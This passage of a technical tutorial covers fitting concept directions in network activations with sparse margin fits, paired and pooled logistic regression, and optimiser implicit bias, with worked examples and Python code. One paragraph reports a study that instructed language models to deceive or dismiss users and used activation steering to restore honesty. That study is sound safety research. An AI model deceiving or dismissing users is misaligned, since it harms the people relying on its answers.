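| Between 1/3 and 0.6 | $(0, 0.5)$ | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 |
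| Above 0.6 | $(0.2, 0.6)$ | 1 and 1 | 0 |

At the zero vector, both pairs miss the margin, so both contribute to the total slack. Their difference vectors add up to $(1, 3)$. Increasing the second coordinate slightly from zero therefore reduces the total slack by 3 per unit and raises the L1 norm by 1 per unit, which lowers the objective only if $3C > 1$. Increasing the first coordinate would reduce the slack by only 1 per unit.

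Once $C$ is above 1/3, the second weight grows until it reaches 0.5. At that point the second pair has its full margin, so its slack is zero. A further unit of weight would reduce only the first pair's slack, by 1, which doesn't offset the added penalty on the weight while $C$ is below 1.

A more efficient way to raise the first pair's score difference is to increase both weights together while holding the second pair at its margin. Adding 2 units to the first weight and 1 to the second does this, since $-2 + 2 \times 1 = 0$. This adds 3 to the L1 norm and raises the first pair's score difference by $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. It lowers the objective if $5C$ is greater than 3, so the solution next changes at $C = 0.6$, jumping to $(0.2, 0.6)$. At exactly $C = 1/3$ or $C = 0.6$, every point between the two neighbouring solutions is equally good.

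The last solution points the same way as the difference in means, $(0.5, 1.5)$. They match in this example because the two difference vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles. If $d_1$ is $(4, 2)$ instead, the strict solution is $(0, 0.5)$, which points in a different direction from the difference in means, $(1.5, 2)$.

Two features of the example do hold in general. First, the fit returns zero as long as $C$ is at most

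$$C_0 = \frac{1}{\max_j \left|\sum_i d_{ij}\right|},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is coordinate $j$ of difference vector $i$. Just above $C_0$, the first coordinate to enter is the one with the largest difference in means, in units of its standard deviation (barring ties). Secondly, the solution changes in steps, so a fine grid of values for $C$ often produces the same vector many times. A sparse fit with a small $C$ thus starts from the difference in means, and with a large $C$ it depends more and more on the pairs that are hardest to order.

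### Why the number of pairs limits the support

Some optimal solution has at most $n$ non-zero coordinates, where $n$ is the number of pairs. To see why, suppose that an optimal $w$ has more. The $n$ score differences depend linearly on these coordinates, and there are more coordinates than score differences, so one can change the coordinates in fixed proportions without changing any score difference or the slack. The L1 norm changes at a constant rate along this path until some coordinate reaches zero. If the rate weren't zero, moving in one of the two directions would lower the norm, and $w$ wouldn't be optimal. So the norm stays constant, and one can keep moving until a coordinate reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most $n$ non-zero coordinates.

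A slightly longer version of the argument tightens the limit to the number of pairs whose score difference is exactly 1. In the table above, there are 0, 1 and 2 such pairs, which matches the numbers of non-zero coordinates.

Because of this limit, a small support is no evidence that the network stores the concept in few places. Suppose a fit to 100 pairs from an AlphaZero layer uses 80 of the 16,384 coordinates. A solution with at most 100 non-zero coordinates would have existed for any concept, and for randomly labelled pairs. The limit can also be too low to recover every coordinate the concept affects. In the earlier illustration where a concept raised 100 coordinates, a fit to 50 pairs could recover at most half of them. If refitting with twice as many pairs roughly doubles the support, the support was probably limited by the number of pairs.

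The guarantee holds for at least one optimal solution, but a solver may return a different one. If two coordinates have identical values in every pair, any division of weight between them gives the same objective value. The simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, puts all the weight on one of them. An interior-point method, which approaches the solution from inside that region, may split it. Plain gradient descent on the hinge loss is even less suitable because its coordinates tend to hover around zero without settling there, so the support depends on the cutoff for treating a coordinate as zero.

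### The margin in L-infinity distance

The ordinary support vector machine is a classifier fitted with the hinge loss and an L2 penalty. It maximizes the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. The L1 version also maximizes this distance but measures it differently.

Suppose every coordinate of a difference vector may be wrong by up to $\delta$. In the worst case for a direction $w$, each coordinate is off by $\delta$ in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, which lowers the score difference by $\delta \|w\|_1$. A pair at the margin, with a score difference of 1, therefore stays in the right order as long as $\delta$ is below $1/\|w\|_1$. Minimising the L1 norm makes this tolerance as large as possible. The tolerance is also the L-infinity distance (the largest gap in any single coordinate) from the pair's difference vector to the boundary where the score difference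 is zero.

In the example, the tolerance is $1/0.8 = 1.25$. Lowering both coordinates of $d_1 = (2, 1)$ by 1.25 gives $(0.75, -0.25)$, which has a score difference of $0.2 \times 0.75 - 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0$.

A single pair with $d = (2, 1)$ shows how L1 and L2 penalties differ. The vector with the smallest L1 norm that gives a score difference of 1 is $(0.5, 0)$, and the one with the smallest L2 norm is $(0.4, 0.2)$. The L1 solution tolerates an error of up to 2 in every coordinate of $d$ before the score difference changes sign, compared with about 1.67 for the L2 solution. The L2 solution tolerates a larger error in Euclidean distance, about 2.24 compared with 2.

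In practice, errors seldom line up against the sign of every weight, so the L1 fit is not necessarily more robust. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ change the score difference by about $\sigma$ times the L2 norm of $w$, so an L2 penalty suits them better. The better argument for an L1 penalty is that most coordinates are unrelated to the concept, but whether this is true depends on the coordinate system.

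### Older versions of the method

Nothing in this fit is specific to neural networks. Bradley and Mangasarian (1998), in *Feature Selection via Concave Minimization and Support Vector Machines*, measured the size of a support vector machine's weights by the L1 norm, which turned the fit into a linear program and set many weights to zero. Zhu, Rosset and colleagues (2003), in *1-norm Support Vector Machines*, argued that this version has an advantage when many of the inputs are irrelevant, and gave an algorithm that computes the solutions for all penalty strengths in one run. Both works fit single labelled examples, with a threshold $b$:

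$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \|w\|_1 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i(w \cdot a_i + b)\bigr),$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$.

The method of fitting to pairs comes from research on search engines. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) took a user's click on a result as a sign that it was better than the higher-ranked results the user had skipped. It fitted a scoring function to these comparisons by requiring the better result to outscore the other by a margin, with slack and an L2 penalty.

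With the loss fixed as the hinge loss, the pairing and the penalty give four combinations:

| | L2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Pooled fit** | ordinary support vector machine; usual concept activation vector | 1-norm support vector machine |
| **Paired fit** | Joachims's ranking method | sparse margin fit of this section |

Comparing the two entries in a row shows whether sparsity helps, and comparing the two entries in a column shows the effect of pairing. LIBLINEAR, a common package for support vector machines, can produce both L2 fits, but it combines the L1 penalty only with the squared hinge loss, so the two L1 fits need a linear program like the one above. For a paired fit, one supplies difference vectors and switches off the threshold, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. To use a paired fit as a detector, one therefore has to choose a threshold afterwards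 from the scores of single inputs.

### Code and the choice of C

The following Python code solves the program with slack and reproduces the table for the two pairs.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import linprog

def fit(D, C):
    # D: one difference vector per row, each column divided by s_j
    n, m = D.shape
    cost = np.concatenate([np.ones(2 * m), C * np.ones(n)])  # u, t, slack
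    A = np.hstack([-D, D, -np.eye(n)])      # -(u - t).d - slack <= -1
    res = linprog(cost, A_ub=A, b_ub=-np.ones(n),
                  bounds=(0, None), method="highs-ds")
    if res.status != 0:
        raise RuntimeError(res.message)
    w = res.x[:m] - res.x[m:2 * m]
    pull = -res.ineqlin.marginals           # influence of each pair, 0 to C
    return w, pull

def pair_ordering(w, D):                    # a tie counts as one half
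    return np.mean((np.sign(D @ w) + 1) / 2)

def choose_C(D_train, D_val):
    C0 = 1 / np.abs(D_train.sum(axis=0)).max()
    grid = C0 * 1.5 ** np.arange(1, 16)
    scores = np.array([pair_ordering(fit(D_train, C)[0], D_val)
                       for C in grid])
    best = scores.max()
    error = np.sqrt(best * (1 - best) / len(D_val))
    return grid[np.argmax(scores >= best - error)]

D = np.array([[2.0, 1.0], [-1.0, 2.0]])
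for C in (0.2, 0.5, 1.0):
    print(C, fit(D, C)[0])                  # (0, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.2, 0.6)
```

The solver setting "highs-ds" selects a simplex method, which returns a corner solution and so stays within the limit on the support. Dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate converts the result for use on raw activations.

The function `choose_C` tries fifteen values of `C`, starting just above the point where the fit stops returning the zero vector. It rates each by held-out pair ordering, the share of validation pairs in which the positive input scores higher, with ties counted as one half. If ties counted as correct, the zero vector would get 100% and always rank first, but under this rule it gets 50%, the same as guessing.

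The function returns the smallest $C$ whose validation score is within one standard error of the best, which usually gives the sparsest vector. If 80% of 100 validation pairs are ordered correctly, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so it is hard to tell 80% from 83%. This rule is a convention, and someone who cares only about detection might prefer the $C$ with the best score. If the chosen $C$ is the largest in the grid, the grid should be extended, unless the total slack is already zero, in which case a larger $C$ changes nothing.

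After choosing $C$, people often refit on the training and validation pairs together. The objective sums slack over pairs, so if the refit uses 100 pairs instead of 80, $C$ should be multiplied by 0.8 to keep the total slack penalty on the same scale.

### A zero vector, an infeasible program, a single dominant pair

A zero vector normally means that $C$ is at or below $C_0$, and increasing $C$ fixes this. If the fit returns zero for every $C$, the difference vectors add up to zero, most likely because a scaling step centred them. The data set may instead contain each difference vector and its negation but have lost the labels that distinguish them. If $C_0$ is finite but much larger than in comparable data sets, some pairs may have their members swapped, so their differences cancel those of other pairs.

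Only the strict program can be infeasible, meaning that no vector satisfies all the constraints. A single pair of identical activations is enough to cause this, since its constraint becomes $0 \ge 1$. So is a pair that appears twice, with its members swapped in one copy. Three or more pairs can also conflict even when any two of them are compatible. For example, the difference vectors $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ sum to zero, so adding their three constraints gives $0 \ge 3$. Such contradictions are rare in a layer with far more coordinates than pairs, because the strict program has a solution whenever no difference vector is a weighted sum of the others. Infeasibility in such a layer therefore suggests a defective pair, but feasibility isn't evidence that the concept is present. One can find the defective pairs by solving the version with slack at a large $C$ and inspecting the pairs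 with a slack of 1 or more.

The third fault is harder to notice because the program runs normally and orders every training pair correctly. If we add the pair $d_3 = (0.1, 0)$ to the two-pair example, its members are so similar that it needs a weight of at least 10 on the first coordinate to reach a score difference of 1. This pair contains the least information about the concept, but it turns the strict solution by 43 degrees, from $(0.2, 0.6)$ to $(10, 5.5)$.

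The variable `pull` in the code shows this. It holds, for each pair, the rate at which the minimum would rise if that pair had to meet a larger margin. These rates are the multipliers used to prove $(0.2, 0.6)$ optimal, where they were 0.6 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second. In the strict solution with three pairs they are 0, 0.5 and 15, so the third pair accounts for 97% of the total.

With slack, no pair's multiplier can exceed $C$, which limits how much a nearly identical pair can affect the solution. For the three pairs, the solution is still $(0.2, 0.6)$ at $C = 1$ and does not change until $C$ reaches 15. Dividing each difference vector by its length also prevents a nearly identical pair from dominating, but it treats that pair's small difference, which may be mostly noise, the same as a clear one. It seems better to keep the lengths, use a moderate $C$, and read the texts or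 positions behind the few pairs with the largest multipliers.

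## Fitting a direction by logistic regression

Logistic regression replaces the hinge loss with a smooth loss under which every example has some influence on the fit, however large its margin. It is the most common way to train a probe, almost always on pooled activations rather than pairs. Comparing a logistic probe with a sparse margin vector therefore usually changes both the loss and the pairing, although either loss can be used with pairs or single activations.

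### The pooled fit and its threshold

A pooled logistic fit models the probability that an input with activation $a$ has the concept as

$$\sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability: −2 becomes 0.12, 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0.88. With labels $y_i$ of $+1$ and $-1$, the fit minimises

$$\sum_i \log\bigl(1 + \exp(-y_i(w \cdot a_i + b))\bigr),$$

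plus an L1 or L2 penalty on $w$ if one wants it. Each term is the negative logarithm of the modelled probability of the correct label.

The intercept $b$ lets the boundary between positives and negatives lie anywhere along $w$. Hsu and colleagues define their logistic probe without an intercept, which forces the boundary through the all-zero activation, a point with no special meaning in most layers. Dividing $w$ by its length $\|w\|_2$ gives a unit direction with a threshold of $-b/\|w\|_2$, and an input that scores above this threshold is more likely than not to have the concept.

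In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) took both the steering direction and the threshold for choosing which tokens to steer from their pooled logistic probe. They gave language models malicious instructions to deceive or dismiss the user, and used steering to restore honesty or compassion. As the model wrote, they edited a token's activation only if it scored below the threshold, either moving it to a fixed score on the positive side or reflecting it across the threshold. Both methods preserved the models' general abilities better than adding the same vector to every token's activation.

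A threshold fitted on one dataset suits another only if positives are about equally common in both. Suppose half the training inputs have the concept but only 1% of new inputs do, and that the activations within each group are distributed as before. The correct intercept is then lower by $\log 99 \approx 4.6$, and the direction stays the same.

### The paired fit

A paired fit leaves scores free to differ between pairs, for instance between chefs and coaches. In a logistic model, this means giving each pair $k$ its own intercept $b_k$. The odds that an input has the concept (the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't) are then $e^{w \cdot a + b_k}$. If exactly one member of the pair has the concept, the probability that it is the one labelled positive is

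$$\frac{e^{w \cdot a_k^{+} + b_k}}{e^{w \cdot a_k^{+} + b_k} + e^{w \cdot a_k^{-} + b_k}} = \sigma(w \cdot d_k),$$

where $d_k$ is the difference vector. The intercept cancels, and the loss becomes

$$\sum_k \log\bigl(1 + \exp(-w \cdot d_k)\bigr).$$

Statisticians call this conditional logistic regression for matched pairs, and medical researchers use it to compare patients with matched controls. One could also estimate every $b_k$ along with $w$. The best $b_k$ puts the boundary midway between the two members of pair $k$, which gives each a margin of $w \cdot d_k / 2$. Without a penalty, the fitted $w$ then has the same direction as the conditional estimate and is exactly twice as long.

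Like the paired margin fit, this one doesn't give a detection threshold. Its probabilities are for comparisons, such as a 90% chance that this input rather than its partner has the concept. For directions without an intercept, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got the highest accuracy by setting the threshold midway between the two groups' mean scores. If the intercepts vary a lot between pairs, no single threshold works well, even for a direction that ranks every pair correctly.

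Logistic regression software requires two classes, so one can negate half of the difference vectors and label those $-1$. This leaves every term of the loss unchanged and, unlike adding a negated copy of each vector, uses each pair only once. As with the margin fit, one should switch off the software's intercept.

### How strongly each example pulls

Each gradient descent step on the loss adds a weighted sum of the difference vectors to $w$. Under the logistic loss, a pair with margin $m = w \cdot d$ has weight $\sigma(-m)$. The table compares this weight, or pull, with the weights under the hinge loss and the squared error $\tfrac12(1-m)^2$.

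| Margin | Hinge | Logistic | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | −2 |

Under the hinge loss, a pair contributes nothing to the gradient once its margin passes 1. Under the logistic loss, a pair's contribution shrinks gradually as its margin grows, so about 19 pairs with a margin of 3 together contribute as much as one pair with a margin of −2, if their difference vectors have the same length and orientation. Under squared error, the loss of the sparse AlphaZero probes in the first table of methods, a pair contributes more the further its margin falls below the target. Pairs above the target contribute with the opposite sign, which lowers scores that are correct but too high.

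The weights also show how a logistic fit relates to the difference in means. With an L2 penalty of $\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$ and a loss multiplied by $C$, the solution satisfies

$$w = C \sum_k \sigma(-w \cdot d_k)\, d_k,$$

which makes the fitted direction a weighted average of the difference vectors. Under a strong penalty $w$ is close to zero, every pair has a pull of about 0.5, and the direction is almost the difference in means. Weakening the penalty shifts the weight towards the pairs that are hard to order. The pooled fit also starts from the difference in means under a strong L2 penalty.

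### Without a penalty, the solver chooses the direction

If some $w$ orders every training pair correctly, doubling it doubles every margin and lowers every term of the loss. A pair with a margin of 1 contributes 0.31 to the loss, which falls to 0.13 when $w$ is twice as long and to 0.00005 when it is ten times as long. The loss approaches zero as $w$ grows, but no finite $w$ makes it zero, as *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains for the pooled case. The weights therefore grow for as long as the solver runs.

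Activations are normally separable, since data with far more coordinates than examples are separable with high probability, as *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) also notes. For this reason, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues reported only the directions of their unpenalised image probes.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on separable data the direction of $w$ tends to the L2 maximum margin, the solution of an ordinary support vector machine that tolerates no errors. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that with a fixed step size the gap to the maximum margin shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$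 after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the gap.

When a paired fit starts from zero, its first gradient step is along the difference in means, because every pair has a weight of 0.5. Without a penalty, later steps turn the probe towards the maximum-margin direction, so the number of steps has much the same effect as a penalty strength. Reports of such a probe should therefore include the number of steps.

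Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers models without an intercept, so it applies directly to the paired loss. For a pooled fit, one can treat the intercept $b$ as the weight of an extra coordinate that always equals 1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also mentions. Gradient descent then maximises a margin computed with $b$ included in the vector's length. This favours boundaries near the origin and can change the fitted direction, so subtracting the mean activation first helps.

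Adam, the most widely used optimiser in deep learning, scales the step in each coordinate by the recent size of that coordinate's gradient, so that all coordinates move by similar amounts. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam tends to a different solution, the one with the maximum L-infinity margin. This margin is defined with a limit on the largest absolute weight, so it differs from the L-infinity distance of the previous section, where the fit limited the L1 norm of the weights.

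The single pair with $d = (2, 1)$ shows how far apart the solutions can be.

| Norm of $w$ that the solution minimises at a margin of 1 | Solution | What leads to its direction |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | $(0.5, 0)$ | an L1 penalty that shrinks to zero |
| L2 | $(0.4, 0.2)$ | gradient descent |
| Largest absolute weight | $(0.33, 0.33)$ | Adam |

Gradient descent starting from zero always steps along $d$. Adam takes equal steps in both coordinates because it cancels out the difference in their gradient sizes. The two resulting directions are 18 degrees apart.

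In a large layer, Adam approaches a solution that is the opposite of sparse. With 100 pairs and 16,384 coordinates, the counting argument that limits an L1 fit to 100 non-zero weights also shows that at least one such solution has 16,285 or more weights of equal magnitude. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw signs of this in their image network. The weights of probes trained with stochastic gradient descent (which uses a random part of the data at each step) formed a single peak around zero, while the weights of probes trained with Adam tended to form two peaks.

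Adam's step size includes a small constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero ($10^{-8}$ by default in PyTorch), and this constant changes the direction that Adam eventually tends to. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) find that once the gradients become smaller than $\epsilon$, Adam's steps resemble those of gradient descent, and the direction eventually tends to the L2 maximum margin. If the step size falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the steps change after on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)^2$ iterations. The direction takes far longer to approach the L2 maximum margin, and the number of iterations it needs grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. Most probes trained with Adam presumably stop training long before then.

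These results assume that Adam uses all the data at every step. With one example per step, Adam converges to the L2 maximum-margin direction on some specially constructed datasets, according to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025). The theorems don't cover L-BFGS, the default solver for logistic regression in the Python library scikit-learn.

A small L2 penalty avoids the whole problem. The penalised loss has exactly one minimum, and any solver that runs to convergence finds it.

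### The sparse margin fit as a limit

An L1 penalty also keeps the weights finite. As its strength goes to zero on separable data, the logistic direction tends to that of the sparse margin fit. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, shows this more generally for a penalty on any L$p$ norm with $p \ge 1$. If the loss falls off fast enough, the fitted direction converges to the one with the largest margin for that norm, or to one of them if several tie.

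"Fast enough" means that as the margin $m$ increases, the ratio of the loss at a slightly smaller margin, such as $0.9m$, to the loss at $m$ grows without limit. The logistic loss qualifies because it is close to $e^{-m}$ at large margins, which makes the ratio about $e^{0.1m}$. The hinge loss also qualifies, because it is zero at a margin of 1 and positive just below. Polynomial losses do not qualify. For a loss of $1/m$, the ratio is always about 1.11.

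As the penalty vanishes, the loss approaches zero, which requires $w$ to grow without bound. For example, two directions with an L1 norm of 1 might both order all 100 pairs correctly, the first with a smallest margin of 1 and the second with 0.9. When both are multiplied by $t$, the first has a total loss of at most about $100e^{-t}$, while the second has a loss of at least about $e^{-0.9t}$ on its worst pair alone. Beyond $t \approx 46$, the first therefore has the lower total loss, however large the second's margins are on the other 99 pairs. Since $w$ eventually grows past any such threshold, its direction approaches the one whose smallest margin is largest.

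The strict sparse margin fit is therefore the limit of the sparse paired logistic fit on the same difference vectors. For pooled data, the limit is the strict 1-norm support vector machine. *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2004) gives a related result for boosting, which builds a classifier by adding simple components one at a time. It shows that boosting approximately minimises its loss under a bound on the L1 norm, and that relaxing the bound leads to the L1 maximum margin.

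Logistic regression may need a large $C$ to get close to its limit. For the pairs $d_1 = (2, 1)$ and $d_2 = (-1, 2)$, the margin fit reaches its final solution of $(0.2, 0.6)$ as soon as $C$ passes 0.6. Replacing the hinge loss with the logistic loss, and changing nothing else, gives the following solutions.

| Value of $C$ | Logistic solution | Angle to $(0.2, 0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.67 | $(0, 0)$ | – |
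| 0.67 to 2.74 | $(0, w_2)$, with $w_2$ rising to 1.27 | 18.4° |
| 10 | $(0.32, 2.11)$ | 9.7° |
| 1,000 | $(1.26, 4.89)$ | 3.9° |
| 1,000,000 | $(2.65, 9.04)$ | 2.1° |

The second coordinate enters at $C = 2/3$, twice the value for the hinge loss, because the gradient at the zero vector weights each pair's difference by 0.5 instead of 1. Both fits select this coordinate first, but the other coordinate enters at a different $C$ for each loss, so the two losses can give different supports at the same $C$. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning $C$ separately for each loss.

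The code from the previous section needs only a new function to fit the paired logistic loss. The function splits each weight into two non-negative parts, as before.

```python
from scipy.optimize import minimize
from scipy.special import expit             # the sigmoid function

def fit_logistic(D, C):
    n, m = D.shape
    def objective(x):
        s = D @ (x[:m] - x[m:])             # score differences
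        value = x.sum() + C * np.logaddexp(0, -s).sum()
        g = -C * (D.T @ expit(-s))          # each pair weighted by its pull
        return value, np.concatenate([1 + g, 1 - g])
    res = minimize(objective, np.zeros(2 * m), jac=True,
                   method="L-BFGS-B", bounds=[(0, None)] * (2 * m),
                   options={"ftol": 1e-12, "maxiter": 10000})
    return res.x[:m] - res.x[m:]

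print(fit_logistic(D, 10))                  # about (0.32, 2.11)
```

There is little reason to pursue the limit for its own sake. Based on statistical intuition and some experiments, Rosset and colleagues expect a fit that keeps its penalty to predict better than the maximum-margin solution, although they have often seen the limit do reasonably well too. The limit is also sensitive to nearly identical pairs, as the margin fit is, and a moderate $C$ reduces this sensitivity.

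### Same loss, different pairs

Changing the pairing can alter the direction far more than changing the loss does. In the earlier example, a concept adds 1 to the first of two coordinates, and brightness shifts both equally. If brightness is $+2$ or $-2$, equally often with and without the concept, the activations with the concept are $(3, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, and those without it are $(2, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$. The first coordinate is the signal plus noise from brightness, and the second is that noise alone.

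A pooled fit learns the direction $(1, -1)$, which subtracts the noise. Both positives then score 1 and both negatives score 0.

Both members of a matched pair have the same brightness, so every difference vector is $(1, 0)$. The second coordinate can't help order the pair, so any penalty on its weight sets that weight to zero, and the fitted direction is $(1, 0)$.

With random pairs, the two members often differ in brightness. The difference vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(5, 4)$ and $(-3, -4)$, and the direction $(1, 0)$ gets the last one wrong. The fit has to cancel the noise again, so it learns $(1, -1)$.

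| Data | Direction with the hinge loss | Direction with the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| Matched pairs | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Random pairs | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |

These are the strict margin solutions and, by the theorem above, the limits of the logistic fits as the penalty goes to zero. They are the same for L1 and L2 penalties. On these data, a pooled logistic probe and a margin fit to matched pairs would differ by 45 degrees, and none of that difference would be due to the loss.

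As before, $(1, 0)$ is better for steering and $(1, -1)$ is better for detection. Along $(1, 0)$, the positives score 3 and −1 and the negatives score 2 and −2, so no threshold classifies more than three of the four correctly. Accuracy on held-out random pairs can distinguish the two directions, but accuracy on held-out matched pairs can't, because both directions order every matched pair correctly.

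Real pairs never match perfectly. Suppose the brightness of the two members differs by up to 0.25 in either direction, so the extreme difference vectors are $(1.25, 0.25)$ and $(0.75, -0.25)$. The strict fit with an L2 penalty then gives $(1.2, -0.4)$, which is 18 degrees from $(1, 0)$. With an L1 penalty, the direction stays at exactly $(1, 0)$ until the mismatch reaches 0.5, half the size of the concept's effect, and then jumps to $(1, -1)$. The L2 fit reaches that same direction gradually. In this example, the L1 penalty keeps small mismatches from changing the direction, but only because the concept affects a single coordinate.

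### When logistic regression agrees with the difference in means

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations explains when the two methods agree. It lists how much each coordinate varies within a group and how the coordinates vary together. If the activations in both groups follow normal distributions with the same $\Sigma$ and with means $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$, the logarithm of the odds that an input has the concept is a linear function of its activation, with weights

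$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}).$$

An unpenalised pooled logistic fit converges to these weights as the amount of data grows. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight on combinations of coordinates that vary a lot for reasons other than the concept. The weights are parallel to the difference in means whenever that difference is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning that multiplying it by $\Sigma$ changes only its length. This is the case, for example, when all coordinates vary equally and independently.

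Suppose brightness has a variance of 4 and each coordinate also has independent noise with a variance of 1. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the logistic weights are proportional to $(5, -4)$. Their cosine with the difference in means, $(1, 0)$, is 0.78. Without the variation in brightness, it would be 1. The cosine can fall much lower when some directions vary far more than others. If the largest variance in any direction is $\kappa$ times the smallest, it can be as low as $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(\kappa + 1)$, which is 0.2 for $\kappa = 100$.

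The same reasoning applies to pairs, with the covariance matrix of the difference vectors in place of $\Sigma$. For random pairs, this matrix is $2\Sigma$, so the direction is the same as in the pooled fit. For matched pairs, brightness cancels and only the independent noise remains, so the logistic fit gives the same direction as the difference in means. Matching therefore changes the logistic direction but not the difference in means.

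The two directions can also agree because there is little training data. On average over 148 concepts, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the logistic and mean-difference directions nearly identical with 10 training points but clearly different with 50. This is probably because a handful of points in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far from one another. No example is then much harder to separate than the rest, so the maximum-margin direction weights them all about equally, as the difference in means does.

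In language models, Herbster and colleagues compared the two directions at every layer and averaged the cosines.

| Concept | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees, and a cosine of 0.80 to 37 degrees. For compassion, then, the choice between the two methods hardly matters. Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower figure for honesty in Qwen to greater overlap between the honest and dishonest activations, which makes the logistic boundary rotate to classify more examples correctly. They suggest that logistic regression may be the better choice in such cases, which is plausible for detection. However, the shared-noise example shows that rotating a direction to improve classification can move it away from the change the concept makes.

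The penalty may also account for part of the gap between the models. Herbster and colleagues used $C = 1.0$ for both, but the same value of $C$ gives a weaker penalty when activations are larger, which lets the logistic direction move further from the difference in means. Refitting at several values of $C$ would show how much of the gap is due to the penalty.

Their data could also be used to test whether pairing the responses changes the fitted direction. Each honest response has a dishonest partner written for the same scenario, but the probe pools them, so differences between scenarios remain in $\Sigma$. A paired logistic fit would cancel whatever the partners share. If the cosine between its direction and the difference in means were well above 0.80 for Qwen, differences between scenarios would probably be the cause of the disagreement between the probe and the difference in means.

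## What an L1 penalty assumes about the coordinates

Rotating a vector leaves its L2 norm unchanged but can change its L1 norm a great deal. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, a vector with a single non-zero coordinate of 1 has an L1 norm of 1, but a random rotation raises this to about 51. An L1 penalty thus favours directions that need only a few of the layer's coordinates. Whatever the loss and the pairing, adding the penalty assumes that the concept has such a direction.

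### A three-coordinate example

If two pairs have the difference vectors $d_1 = (c, 2, 0)$ and $d_2 = (c, 0, 2)$, where $c$ is close to 1, both the hinge loss and the logistic loss give the directions in this table.

| Penalty | $c = 1.1$ | $c = 0.9$ | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 1, 1)$ | 0 |
| L2 | $(1.1, 1, 1)$ | $(0.9, 1, 1)$ | 0.996 |

A weight of 1 on the first coordinate raises both score differences by $c$. The same total weight, split equally between the other two coordinates, raises both by 1. For the same score differences, the first option therefore has the smaller L1 penalty when $c$ is above 1, and the second when $c$ is below 1. Either option can produce any pair of equal score differences, and the loss depends only on those differences, so the penalty alone determines the choice between them. The result therefore holds at every $C$ large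 enough to give a non-zero vector. With an L2 penalty, the solution is an equally weighted sum of the difference vectors, so it points along $(c, 1, 1)$ and its direction changes only slightly as $c$ changes.

Both L1 answers order both pairs correctly for either value of $c$, so we can't tell from training accuracy which is right. A different estimate of one standard deviation can cause the jump, even if the network stays the same. Each coordinate is divided by its estimated standard deviation, so an estimate 22% higher for the first coordinate turns a $c$ of 1.1 into 0.9. With 50 examples, an error of 10% in such an estimate is normal.

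Rotating the second and third coordinates by 45 degrees makes the new second coordinate the sum of the old two divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and the new third their difference divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The pairs become $(c, 1.41, -1.41)$ and $(c, 1.41, 1.41)$. A weight of 1 on the new second coordinate raises both score differences by 1.41, more than the same weight on the first coordinate does when $c = 1.1$. The L1 solution is now $(0, 0.71, 0)$, which is the direction $(0, 1, 1)$ in the old coordinates. The rotation preserves the information in the activations, but the fitted L1 direction has turned by 90 degrees. The L2 direction, converted back to the old coordinates, hasn't moved.

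Adding an L2 penalty to the L1 penalty (the elastic net) makes the jump smaller. If the strict margin fit minimises $\|w\|_1 + \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$, the directions at $c = 1.1$ and $c = 0.9$ have a cosine of 0.93, but all three weights are now non-zero.

### Few relevant coordinates and few examples

The theoretical case for an L1 penalty is that a fit can need relatively few examples when only a few of many coordinates matter. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, considered logistic regression with $m$ coordinates, of which only $r$ are needed to predict the label well. When the strength of the L1 penalty is chosen on held-out data, the number of examples that guarantees nearly the same performance as the best $r$-coordinate model grows with $\log m$, times a polynomial in $r$ and a few other quantities. Going from 256 to 16,384 coordinates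 multiplies $m$ by 64 but $\log m$ by only 1.75.

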